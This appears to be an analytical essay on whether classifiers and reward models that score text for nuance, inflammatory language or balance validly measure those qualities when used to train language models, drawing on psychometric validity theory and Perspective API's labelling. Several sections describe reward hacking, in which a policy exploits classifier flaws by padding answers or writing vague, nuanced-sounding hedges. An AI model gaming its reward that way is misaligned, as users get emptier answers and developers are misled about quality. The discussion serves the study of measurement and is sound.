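# Construct validity of classifiers that score text for nuance, inflammatory language and balance when used to train AI

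## How a judgement about text becomes a training signal

Companies that build language models use automated scores to decide which documents a model learns from, which of its answers a user sees and which of its habits to strengthen with further training. Some scores concern plain matters, such as whether a program runs, while others are named for value-laden qualities, such as nuance, inflammatory language or political balance. These names describe a text and also praise or fault it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named for.

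Researchers in psychology, education and political science developed that idea, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied it to computer systems. Toxicity scores are a well-known attempt to measure a value-laden quality of text. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from the makers of Perspective API, a free service for scoring comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". They built the service to help moderators, commenters and readers. Developers now also train models towards qualities of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company rewards its Claude models for answers that come closer to a list of written traits, one of which is to explain different perspectives "with nuance". Anthropic's *An update on our election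 safeguards* (2026) describes the same practice.

Suppose someone asks whether voters should have to show photo identification. A blunt answer might be, "No. Voter ID laws are a cynical trick to stop poor people voting." A two-sided answer might be, "Supporters say ID checks prevent fraud and raise trust in results. Opponents say some eligible voters lack the documents. Much depends on how common fraud is and how easily people can get an ID." Most readers would probably call the two-sided answer more nuanced. Someone has to convert that judgement into numbers before a training program can use it.

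### From two answers to two numbers

A developer first defines the quality to be scored, which is called the construct. For example, they might define a text as nuanced if it acknowledges more than one consideration and explains when each matters. The operationalization is the procedure that turns the construct into numbers (instructions, labels, model, score). Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher could operationalize it as income, but this would underestimate the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. Even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to include hair and shoes.

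People then label examples. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) describes this step for classifiers built at Jigsaw, a Google unit. Between three and ten raters read each comment and tag whether it has the attribute, and the label is the share who say yes. If eight of ten raters tagged the two-sided answer as nuanced and one of ten tagged the blunt answer, the labels would be 0.8 and 0.1. The Jigsaw team collected thousands of labelled comments per attribute and adjusted a language model until its outputs came close to the labels. The resulting model, called a classifier, takes in new text and returns a number between 0 and 1.

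That number estimates how likely a reader is to see the attribute in the text, not how much of the attribute the text has. A comment that nearly everybody finds slightly nuanced can therefore score higher than a subtler one that only some readers consider nuanced.

The wording of the definition also affects the labels. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) ran two pilot studies, each with 40 crowdworkers, on attributes such as reasoning, curiosity and respect. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha rose from 0.09–0.25 in the first pilot to 0.12–0.43 in the second, after the team refined its definitions. Even at 0.43, the labels contain a lot of disagreement, which a classifier trained on them would learn from.

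### Reward models and judges

A classifier of this sort needs a definition and a set of labels for each quality. A reward model can do without the definition. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the model learns to give preferred answers higher scores. The usual assumption, set out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

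$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $R$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred; with a gap of 2, the higher-scoring answer has about an 88% chance. If raters tend to prefer two-sided answers about voter ID, the reward model will give higher scores to those answers, and to whatever else those raters liked. Raters may also use the same word for different qualities. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

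A judge is a general language model that receives the text to score along with written criteria, called a rubric, and it needs no labels. Anthropic uses one to test for political bias. Researchers send a model two requests on one topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of voter ID and one for an essay against, and a Claude model grades the pair for even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing perspectives and refusals. The scores still depend heavily on how the judge applies the rubric. Anthropic also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as a grader, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request.

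### Where the score goes

Developers can use any of these instruments in four ways. One is to filter training data by scoring every document in a collection and dropping those below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 for nuance would remove a web page that consisted of the blunt answer, so the model would never learn from it.

They can also generate or collect several texts and keep the best. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) does this with human comments about campus protests. The researchers scored each comment by averaging Perspective's seven bridging attributes, which are experimental scores for qualities such as nuance, reasoning and respect that aim to identify constructive comments. For each question, they picked the eight comments with the highest average. When the texts are a model's own answers, this technique is called rejection sampling, and *Learning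 a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) lists it as one of the two popular ways to use a reward model.

In evaluation, the developer scores a sample of the model's answers and reports the result without changing the model. Anthropic, for example, reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar effort to turn principles into "a measurable signal".

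The remaining use is reinforcement learning, which uses the score itself as the reward. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are closely related, since both assign a number to the quality of generated text. Developers can therefore take a score they used to evaluate one model and use it to train the next with little technical effort.

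### What reinforcement learning maximizes

In reinforcement learning the language model under training, called the policy, writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes likelier to write the kind that scored well. The standard objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

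Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is a prompt from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the answer the policy writes, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of that answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and answers, so the left-hand part is the average score of the policy's answers.

The right-hand part is a penalty for drift. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it. KL is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become, averaged over the answers the policy now writes. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers estimate this token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and add the score at the end of the answer. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the starting model wrote the two-sided answer once in a thousand tries and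 the policy writes it once in a hundred, the logarithm of that tenfold rise is about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.23, which is subtracted from the answer's score of 0.8.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the two-sided answer scores 0.8 and the blunt one 0.1, the frequency of the two-sided answer relative to the blunt one roughly doubles when $\beta = 1$ and grows by a factor of about 1,100 when $\beta = 0.1$.

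In practice, training approaches that solution by trial and error. In one common method, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used this method to train for viewpoint coverage, which is related to balance. Their main reward was the share of viewpoints on a reference list that an answer matched. A separate test used a model of logical entailment to measure how well answers reflected the reference viewpoints, and the average score for a small Qwen model rose from 16.6 to 46.7. Training on a score for viewpoint coverage can therefore substantially change what a model writes.

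The word "nuance" appears nowhere in the objective. Whatever the developer meant by it reaches the policy only through $r$.

### A repeatable score and a valid one

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when raters, wording, occasion or version change. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. A reliable measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high.

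*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes the same contrast as one between random and systematic error. Averaging more measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. As Jacobs and Wallach note, people tend to overstate their height on dating sites, men more often and by more than women. The average of a million such profiles would still be too high. Agreement between graders likewise doesn't rule out systematic error. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% between human graders. This is good evidence of consistency, but it leaves open whether the models are grading even-handedness or something that resembles it. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues note more generally that agreement gives no insight into the validity of the concept.

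Theorists differ over what evidence validity requires, but nearly all would want more than the usual test of a classifier. In that test the developer sets some labelled comments aside, trains the classifier on the rest and checks its scores against the hidden labels. Saltz and colleagues reported 0.857 for constructiveness, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. They left a nuance classifier out of their study because it did less well on this test. A high result means the classifier can predict what similar raters would tag under the same instructions. If those raters mistook length or a polite tone for nuance, the hidden labels contain the same mistake, and a classifier that learned to reward length would pass.

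A mismatch of this sort has done harm in medicine. Some American health systems used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care, assuming that the patients who cost the most needed the most care. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. A model could therefore predict costs very accurately and still rank needs wrongly. In the system that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

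Toxicity scores have shown a milder form of the problem. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with participants' ratings. Of the comments that the classifier scored high but participants did not find toxic, 82% contained profanity, including one that began "Damn cultural colloquialisms". The classifier also missed comments that attacked identity groups without using crude words. Participants' ratings are only one way to measure toxicity, so the comparison cannot establish whether the classifier or the participants were right about each comment. Still, the pattern suggests that the classifier had partly learned to detect swearing.

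### Why a reward asks more of a score than a description does

A newspaper can use a classifier that partly tracks length to check whether its comment section has become more nuanced. In ordinary comments, length and nuance may well be correlated, and as long as they are, the average score will rise or fall with nuance.

Reinforcement learning removes that protection, because the policy writes new text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. A third answer about voter ID might read, "This is a complex issue with many perspectives. Some people feel strongly one way, others feel differently, and it is important to weigh all sides." It contains no information about voter ID, but it sounds nuanced, and a classifier that learned from surface cues might give it 0.9. By the formula above, with $\beta = 0.1$, training would multiply its frequency relative to the informative two-sided answer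 by 2.7. A short reply such as "Yes, if the state issues the ID free and brings it to people who cannot travel" could become rare because it is brief and takes a side, even though it states a real condition.

A policy can learn to exploit flaws in the classifier's score without any intention to cheat. If even one in a thousand sampled answers gets a high score because of a flaw, training makes that kind of answer slightly more common, so it appears more often in later samples and is reinforced again. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers also favours those that benefit from flaws, but it can only pick from what the model already writes.

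Fu and colleagues saw a version of this. When they removed the part of the reward that favoured distinct viewpoints, answers kept growing longer after about the twentieth training step, although no part of the reward measured length. Longer answers had more chances to match the reference list, but they did no better on the separate entailment test than answers trained with the full reward (53.9 against 54.6 on questions with five reference viewpoints). The researchers call this a form of reward hacking, and answers stopped growing when they restored the missing part.

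Length is probably a weak point for nuance scores too, since *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* mentions that Perspective gives longer texts higher scores. Gehrmann notes that researchers have also found reward models that score a confident tone more highly and weight style over content, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The drift penalty helps only in part. It limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it penalizes a move towards nuance as much as an equally large move towards padding. Training on a flawed score can therefore keep raising the score after quality has stopped improving, which researchers call overoptimization.

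A developer who wants to use a nuance score as a reward thus needs evidence about the text the policy will write once training has begun to favour high scores. Held-out comments cannot supply that evidence, because they come from the same pool as the comments the classifier was trained on, and the people who wrote them were not trying to raise its score.

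## What makes a score of a contested quality valid

How much evidence a nuance score needs depends on how one defines validity, which psychologists have debated since the 1950s. Their debate was about tests of people, such as measures of anxiety or intelligence, but most of their arguments also apply to scores of text. In both cases, there is no independent measure to check whether the score reflects the quality it is named after.

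### Cronbach and Meehl's network

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with qualities for which no single outcome can serve as the standard. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is all we need to know if the only aim is to predict sweating. But if someone proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with social class and career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

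Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called the laws that link a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network. On their account, a score is valid to the extent that it fits the network's predictions. For nuance, these might be that deleting the conditions from an answer lowers its score, that equally careful essays for and against voter ID score about the same, and that classifiers built by different teams rank texts similarly.

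Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of one quality. Discriminant evidence shows that a score can be distinguished from scores for other qualities. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting both at once by measuring several qualities with several methods. Suppose that people and a classifier rate the same 500 answers for both nuance and politeness. The classifier's nuance scores correlate 0.5 with people's nuance ratings, which suggests some agreement, but 0.8 with its own politeness scores. The classifier is then probably measuring how pleasant the writing is in both cases. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

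Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put a rough lower bound on contamination. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. Similarly, if a nuance score correlated 0.6 with length, at least 36% of its reliable variation would come from something other than nuance. But this assumes that nuance is independent of length, which is doubtful because stating conditions takes words. The developer has to define the quality before interpreting the result.

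Their remarks on coaching are the most relevant to training. They cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, who argued that if coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the rise counts in favour of the test, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Reinforcement learning is coaching on a huge scale, so by this standard a nuance score that rises while the answers get vaguer is a poor measure of nuance, however well it did on ordinary comments.

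### Consequences, arguments and causes

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on test scores, not of the test itself. He named two main threats to validity: construct underrepresentation, where a measure is too narrow and misses parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where other things affect the score. A nuance classifier that mostly responded to phrases like "on the other hand" would have both faults, since it would miss conditions stated in other words and reward balancing phrases that add nothing.

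Messick also counted the social consequences of a score as evidence about its validity, but bad consequences count against validity only if they come from one of those two faults. Suppose a developer rewards a model for nuance, and users then complain that it hedges about whether vaccines cause autism. If the classifier mistakes hedging for nuance, the complaint is evidence against the score. If the answers are more nuanced but users find them tiring, Messick would treat the complaint as a matter of policy.

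He thought that the name of a construct also conveys values. A score called "number of considerations mentioned" could have the same numbers as one called "nuance", but few people would assume that every answer should mention more considerations.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to so broad a notion of validity, arguing that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what scores mean and whether a proposed use of them is justified. Keeping these apart seems sensible when a score only describes text. It is harder when the score is used as a reward, because that use changes the texts being scored, which may change what a given score means.

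Kane (1990) complained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the literature gave plenty of guidance on how to collect evidence but much less on which evidence a particular case requires. He proposed writing out the claims that lead from a performance to a decision, then looking for evidence on each. In a later example, he examined seven assumptions behind using a test to assign students to remedial algebra or to calculus. Messick, discussing this example, pointed out that Kane had not examined whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as a total score allows. Averaging Perspective's seven bridging attributes raises the same problem, since a very respectful comment can outrank a more nuanced one.

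The approach also makes clear how much a developer is claiming. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies it to machine learning, notes that more general conclusions require stronger conditions and more evidence. For example, showing that a model gives better political answers after training on the score takes far more evidence than showing that an answer names two considerations.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Causation is difficult to check in people, because nobody can slightly raise a person's intelligence and repeat the test. Text is easier to experiment on. A researcher can add a genuine condition to an answer, cut the same number of words elsewhere and see whether the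 score changes.

The difficult requirement is that the quality exists. A text either states a condition or it doesn't, but it is unclear whether nuance is a single property beyond such features, or whether it depends partly on the reader. Perhaps only the parts can be measured validly. A developer could still use such measures, and might even do better to reward the parts separately.

### Which account suits language models

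Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares these accounts as foundations for claims that language models can reason. He groups Messick and Kane under a single account, centred on the inferences people draw from scores, and objects that it offers little help in working out what the construct is. He argues against Borsboom that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Research into models' inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition.

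Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach. In his view, researchers should start with an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. They should then build tests of narrow tasks, combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether the scores of many models correlate as the theory predicts. If they don't, either the test or the theory could be at fault, and he would usually suspect the test first.

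This advice carries over to nuance only in part. A developer can check a large network quickly by scoring the same texts with dozens of classifiers, just as one can quickly give a model many tests. But Freiesleben can borrow his network from decades of research on human abilities, while the theory of what nuance in a text should correlate with is much less settled. When a prediction fails, it will often be reasonable to attribute the failure to the theory rather than the classifier.

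He also accepts that his preferred account would need to draw on Messick and Kane to address the ethical or legal implications of scores. A developer who uses a score as a reward has to consider those implications from the start. The developer probably needs a network to establish what "nuance" means and Kane's kind of argument to justify training on it.

### Fixing the construct before measuring it

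In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier separated these problems by distinguishing the background concept, which is everything people associate with a word such as "democracy", from the systematized concept, which is the specific definition a researcher adopts. Researchers then choose observable indicators of that definition and apply them to cases to produce scores. For Adcock and Collier, measurement validity concerns whether the indicators and scores capture the systematized concept. The choice of definition is a separate question that needs its own arguments.

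Jacobs and Wallach similarly separate a construct from its operationalization. In a 2025 position paper, Wallach and colleagues argued that people who evaluate generative AI often go straight from the background concept to a measurement instrument.

Suppose the classifier gives the vague answer about voter ID a score of 0.9 for nuance. If the developer's definition of nuance requires actual considerations, the classifier is wrong, because the answer names none. If the definition is "sounds open to other views", the classifier is right and the definition is bad. Without a written definition, nobody can tell whether to fix the classifier or the definition, and the developer may spend months collecting better labels for the wrong quality.

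### Qualities without a neutral definition

Some philosophers would doubt that the definition can be fixed so easily. W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are essentially contested. They name a valued achievement with several parts, and people weigh the parts differently, so disputes over their proper use continue indefinitely, with good reasons on each side. Nuance has some of these features. One reader may care most about the number of considerations and another about whether the writer gets the exceptions right. But nuance may not meet all of Gallie's conditions, and political balance comes closer. Gallie also expected rival users of a concept to know that they are rivals, and few people have fought over the word "nuance".

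Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty in 1985 when he discussed thick concepts such as cruelty and courage. Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, but calling it cruel also gives a reason against it. Williams doubted that anyone could remove the evaluation and keep a neutral description that covers the same cases. A person who didn't see the point of condemning cruelty would not know how to apply the word to a new kind of case.

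A classifier can reproduce people's use of "nuanced" without caring about anything, on texts similar to the ones they labelled. This does not clearly refute Williams, because if he is right, the classifier should make mistakes on new kinds of text, which a policy under training produces. Such mistakes would be at most weak support for him, since classifiers also fail on unfamiliar pictures of cats, and identifying a cat requires no value judgement.

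Anna Alexandrova, who writes about the science of well-being, calls an empirical hypothesis mixed if the definition of one of its variables presupposes a judgement about what is good. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example, because even with excellent data it depends on a view of what it is for a life to go well. "This training method makes answers more nuanced" is also a mixed claim. Alexandrova asks researchers who make such claims to state their value judgements openly and check them with the people affected.

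### How far a stated definition helps

The usual reply is that a measure need only be valid relative to a stated definition and purpose. For example, a newspaper can announce that it defines a "nuanced" comment as one that gives at least one reason on each side, and that it will use the score to choose which comments to feature. The reply seems good enough in this case, because readers who dislike the definition can still agree that the score fits it, and they lose little, since they can scroll down or read another paper.

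It becomes weaker when one score shapes the answers that everybody gets. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this difficulty, using aggressiveness as an example. Suppose one psychologist uses the word only for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. They concluded that "public validation is impossible" unless a construct's users accept substantially the same network.

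Someone who believes that voter ID laws exist to keep poor people from voting may regard the two-sided answer as false balance, and think that a nuanced answer would explain the history of such laws. She can accept that the answer deserves its 0.8 under the developer's definition without agreeing that it is nuanced, or that a model should write more like it. The developer needs that last claim to justify the training, and stating a definition doesn't establish it.

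The disagreement may also reappear within the definition. If nuance means acknowledging the relevant considerations, raters have to decide which ones are relevant, and they will disagree partly for the same reasons as before. The developer could use a more mechanical definition, such as whether the answer mentions both a supporter's view and an opponent's view. More people would then agree on the labels, but fewer would think the labels capture what they wanted.

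Messick recommended deliberately taking several value perspectives to find rival explanations of a score. A developer could apply this by writing three definitions that opposing groups would each endorse, building a score for each and comparing how the scores rank the same answers. The philosophical dispute makes little practical difference where the rankings agree. Any disagreements at least show the developer on which questions the reward favors one side.

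### How often developers justify their measures

All of this assumes that developers state a definition and argue for their measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often researchers do so for language model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered 21 questions about the quality it targets, its tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

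Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition. They noted that benchmarks for alignment often target contested qualities such as harmlessness. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar qualities, an obvious source of convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

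The 53.4% probably overstates good practice, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, since two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles and their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample covers neither reward models nor benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues therefore provide little direct evidence about the scores that companies train on, though unpublished rewards probably don't come with more careful arguments than published benchmarks.

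### The argument for a nuance reward, written out

Kane's method is easiest to judge on a definite case. A developer plans to use a nuance classifier as a reward on political questions, such as the one about voter ID, so that users get better answers. The plan is justified only if all of these claims hold:

1. The raters applied the written definition. They tagged the two-sided answer because it gives considerations and explains when they matter, and would not have tagged it just for being longer or calmer than the blunt one.
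2. The classifier reproduces the raters' judgements on comments it has not seen.
3. A higher score means more nuance, and not just more readers who would see some.
4. The score is reliable across raters, instructions and versions of the classifier.
5. What is true of people's comments is also true of a language model's answers, which tend to be longer and more polite.
6. It stays true while training favours high scores, whatever tricks the policy stumbles on.
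7. Nuance in the defined sense does readers some good, for instance by helping them understand why people disagree about voter ID.
8. More of it is better on the prompts used in training. Someone who asks when the polls close needs a time.
9. The people who will receive the answers can accept the definition, or the developer has a good reason to use it over their objections.
10. The benefit outweighs whatever the reward displaces, such as accuracy or brevity, and a cheaper method, such as simply instructing the model to explain both sides, would not do as well.

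The standard test on held-out comments provides evidence for the second claim and almost nothing else. Some of the remaining claims need experiments on text or readers, and the choice of whose definition to use also needs a justification that experiments can't provide. Evidence that the score stays valid when used in training goes out of date, because each round of training produces a policy that writes somewhat different text.

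## How nuance and inflammatory language are defined and labelled

A developer has to write definitions that raters can apply to a few sentences from a stranger. Perspective API is a good example because Jigsaw and outside researchers have published much of the wording of its definitions and many details of its labelling.

### The bridging attributes

Jigsaw defines each of its seven bridging attributes in one sentence. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these definitions, and the table shortens them.

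| Attribute | What the comment must do |
|---|---|
| Nuance | Include several points of view, to try to give a full picture or add useful detail or context |
| Reasoning | Make specific or well-reasoned points that improve understanding of the topic, without disrespect or provocation |
| Curiosity | Try to clarify something, or ask a follow-up question, to understand a person or idea better |
| Personal story | Support its statements with a personal experience or story |
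| Affinity | Refer to interests, motives or outlooks that the author shares with others |
| Compassion | Identify with other people's feelings, or show concern or support for them |
| Respect | Show deference or appreciation, or acknowledge another person's validity |

Raters could read the sentence defining nuance in two ways. On a strict reading, a comment must give several points of view to complete the picture or add detail. On a loose reading, useful detail is enough. The grammar of the original supports the strict reading, but a crowdworker in a hurry might not notice. The answer "Yes, if the state issues the ID free and brings it to people who cannot travel" has one point of view and a useful detail, so it counts as nuanced only on the loose reading.

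Neither reading requires the comment to explain how the points of view relate to each other. An answer that lists one reason for voter ID and one against qualifies, as does one that works out when each reason should prevail. Raters can only say yes or no, so they cannot record that the second answer is better.

Saltz and colleagues had earlier used the same sentence that defines reasoning, word for word, to define constructiveness. The two qualities are not obviously the same. For example, a proof that another commenter has contradicted himself is good reasoning, but it may not help the discussion. "Reasoning" also sounds more like a neutral description than "constructiveness" does, although raters working from that sentence would be looking for the same thing under either name.

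The sentence ends with "without disrespect or provocation", which makes civility part of the definition of reasoning. A comment that refutes a claim with careful evidence and then calls the person who made it a fraud does not count as reasoning. A low score can therefore mean that the argument is poor or that it is rude. If a researcher finds that comments with high reasoning scores are rarely toxic, part of that finding follows from the definition rather than from how people argue.

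The definitions of nuance and reasoning also overlap, since one mentions a "full picture" and the other a "fuller understanding". Kyrychenko and colleagues used Perspective to score chatbot answers from more than 7,500 conversations. The nuance and reasoning scores were so closely correlated that the researchers multiplied them into a single variable. People tended to give higher ratings to answers that scored well on it, but we can't tell from this whether they liked the answers for including several viewpoints or for making specific points.

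### Inflammatory language and the author's intent

Perspective also has an experimental attribute called INFLAMMATORY. The documentation of *peRspective*, a package for using the service from the R programming language, gives its full definition as "Intending to provoke or inflame".

The service has no access to a writer's intentions. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) explains that it scores each text by itself, without the surrounding conversation or the commenter's history. Someone who writes "Voter ID laws are a cynical trick to stop poor people voting" may be trying to start a fight, or may be sincerely answering a request for an opinion. The comment is inflammatory under the definition only in the first case, but the classifier has to give it the same score in both. At best, it can estimate how often people who write such things mean to provoke, and that probably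 differs between a newspaper's comment section and a seminar. The definition fits a language model's answers even less well, because it is unclear whether a model intends to provoke anyone.

Jigsaw could instead have defined the quality by its effect on readers, but that definition would cover different texts. In *Inflammatory Language*, Lepore (2024) argues that a slur's usual spoken or written form triggers offence, rather than its meaning. That would explain why slurs can offend even inside quotation marks. In one of his cases, the speaker in a language class announced a Mandarin word that means "that" and sounds like an English racial slur. A definition based on effect might include this case, which one based on intent would exclude. Lepore's argument is only about slurs, and plenty of inflammatory writing contains none, but it shows how widely a speaker's intent and the effect of their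 words can differ.

Crowdworkers label comments for most of Perspective's attributes, but the INFLAMMATORY labels come from moderators at the *New York Times*, who tagged each comment they rejected with a reason. The newspaper shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. Bassey Etim, a former community editor there, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments had been given the same tag, "inflammatory", and that his team would have used finer tags if they had known what the data would be for.

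A tag that covers most rejections probably covers many kinds of comment, and may mean something closer to "unsuitable for this newspaper" than "intending to provoke". The moderators were also making an editorial decision, so a provocative comment that they approved because it made a good point is presumably labelled as not inflammatory. The tags can still be useful, since professional moderators may be better than crowdworkers at recognising a taunt, and Etim said that the resulting model worked well enough for the paper. But a moderation team wants to predict its own decisions, while a developer who trains a model to avoid inflammatory language wants to measure a quality that exists outside the *Times*. Jigsaw itself advised against using its experimental attributes in real-world settings.

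Other schemes put provocation in different categories. Perspective's definition of an insult includes "inflammatory" comments about a person or group. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020), which describes a set of about 44,000 labelled comments, has a single category for comments that are "antagonistic, insulting, provocative or trolling" and a separate one for hostile comments. If classifiers trained on these schemes disagree about a comment, each may still be correctly reproducing the labels it was trained on.

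### Two definitions of toxicity

Toxicity has much more training data than the bridging attributes, but its definition is no clearer. The public definition covers a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions to crowdworkers, which Rieder and Skop quote, covered a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "*or* otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" (emphasis added). In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a critical review written as the service prepares to close, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the first definition requires both conditions and the second only one.

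Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are rude, 12 are likely to make people leave, and 8 are both. The public definition covers only the 8 comments that are both, while the instructions cover all 24 that are either. The extra 16 might include a rude joke that nobody minds and a polite but graphic description of an injury. Someone who had read only the public definition would think high scores for these comments were mistakes, even if the classifier had learned its labels perfectly.

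The mismatch matters if a comment's rudeness does not reliably predict whether people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it does not, including an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The rating task was also difficult. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", with eight examples to guide them. They had to predict how other people would react without knowing who those people were or seeing the surrounding conversation.

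### How much a label can vary

The labels for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories came from simpler yes-or-no tags, but only three to ten raters tagged each comment. Saltz and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on these labels. This version converts text into numbers instead of continuing it.

Each label estimates what share of all possible raters would say yes. If the raters are a random sample and judge independently, its standard error is roughly:

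$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a label is the share of raters who tag a comment as nuanced, its standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the label and $n$ is the number of raters. If six of ten raters tag the comment, the label is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15, and the 95% Wilson interval for the true share is 0.31 to 0.83. If two of three tag it, the label is 0.67, the standard error is about 0.27, and the interval is 0.21 to 0.94. The second result is therefore compatible with only about a fifth of people finding the comment nuanced, or with nearly all of them doing so.

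Small panels also hide disagreement. If half of all raters would call the two-sided answer about voter ID nuanced, a panel of three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the answer will get a label of 0 or 1, as if there were no dispute. A panel of ten will be unanimous only about once in 500 times.

These errors partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of comments, so a classifier can be more accurate than a typical label. Systematic errors remain. If a hundred raters all used the loose reading of nuance, they would produce a very precise label for the wrong quality.

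### What the reported accuracy means

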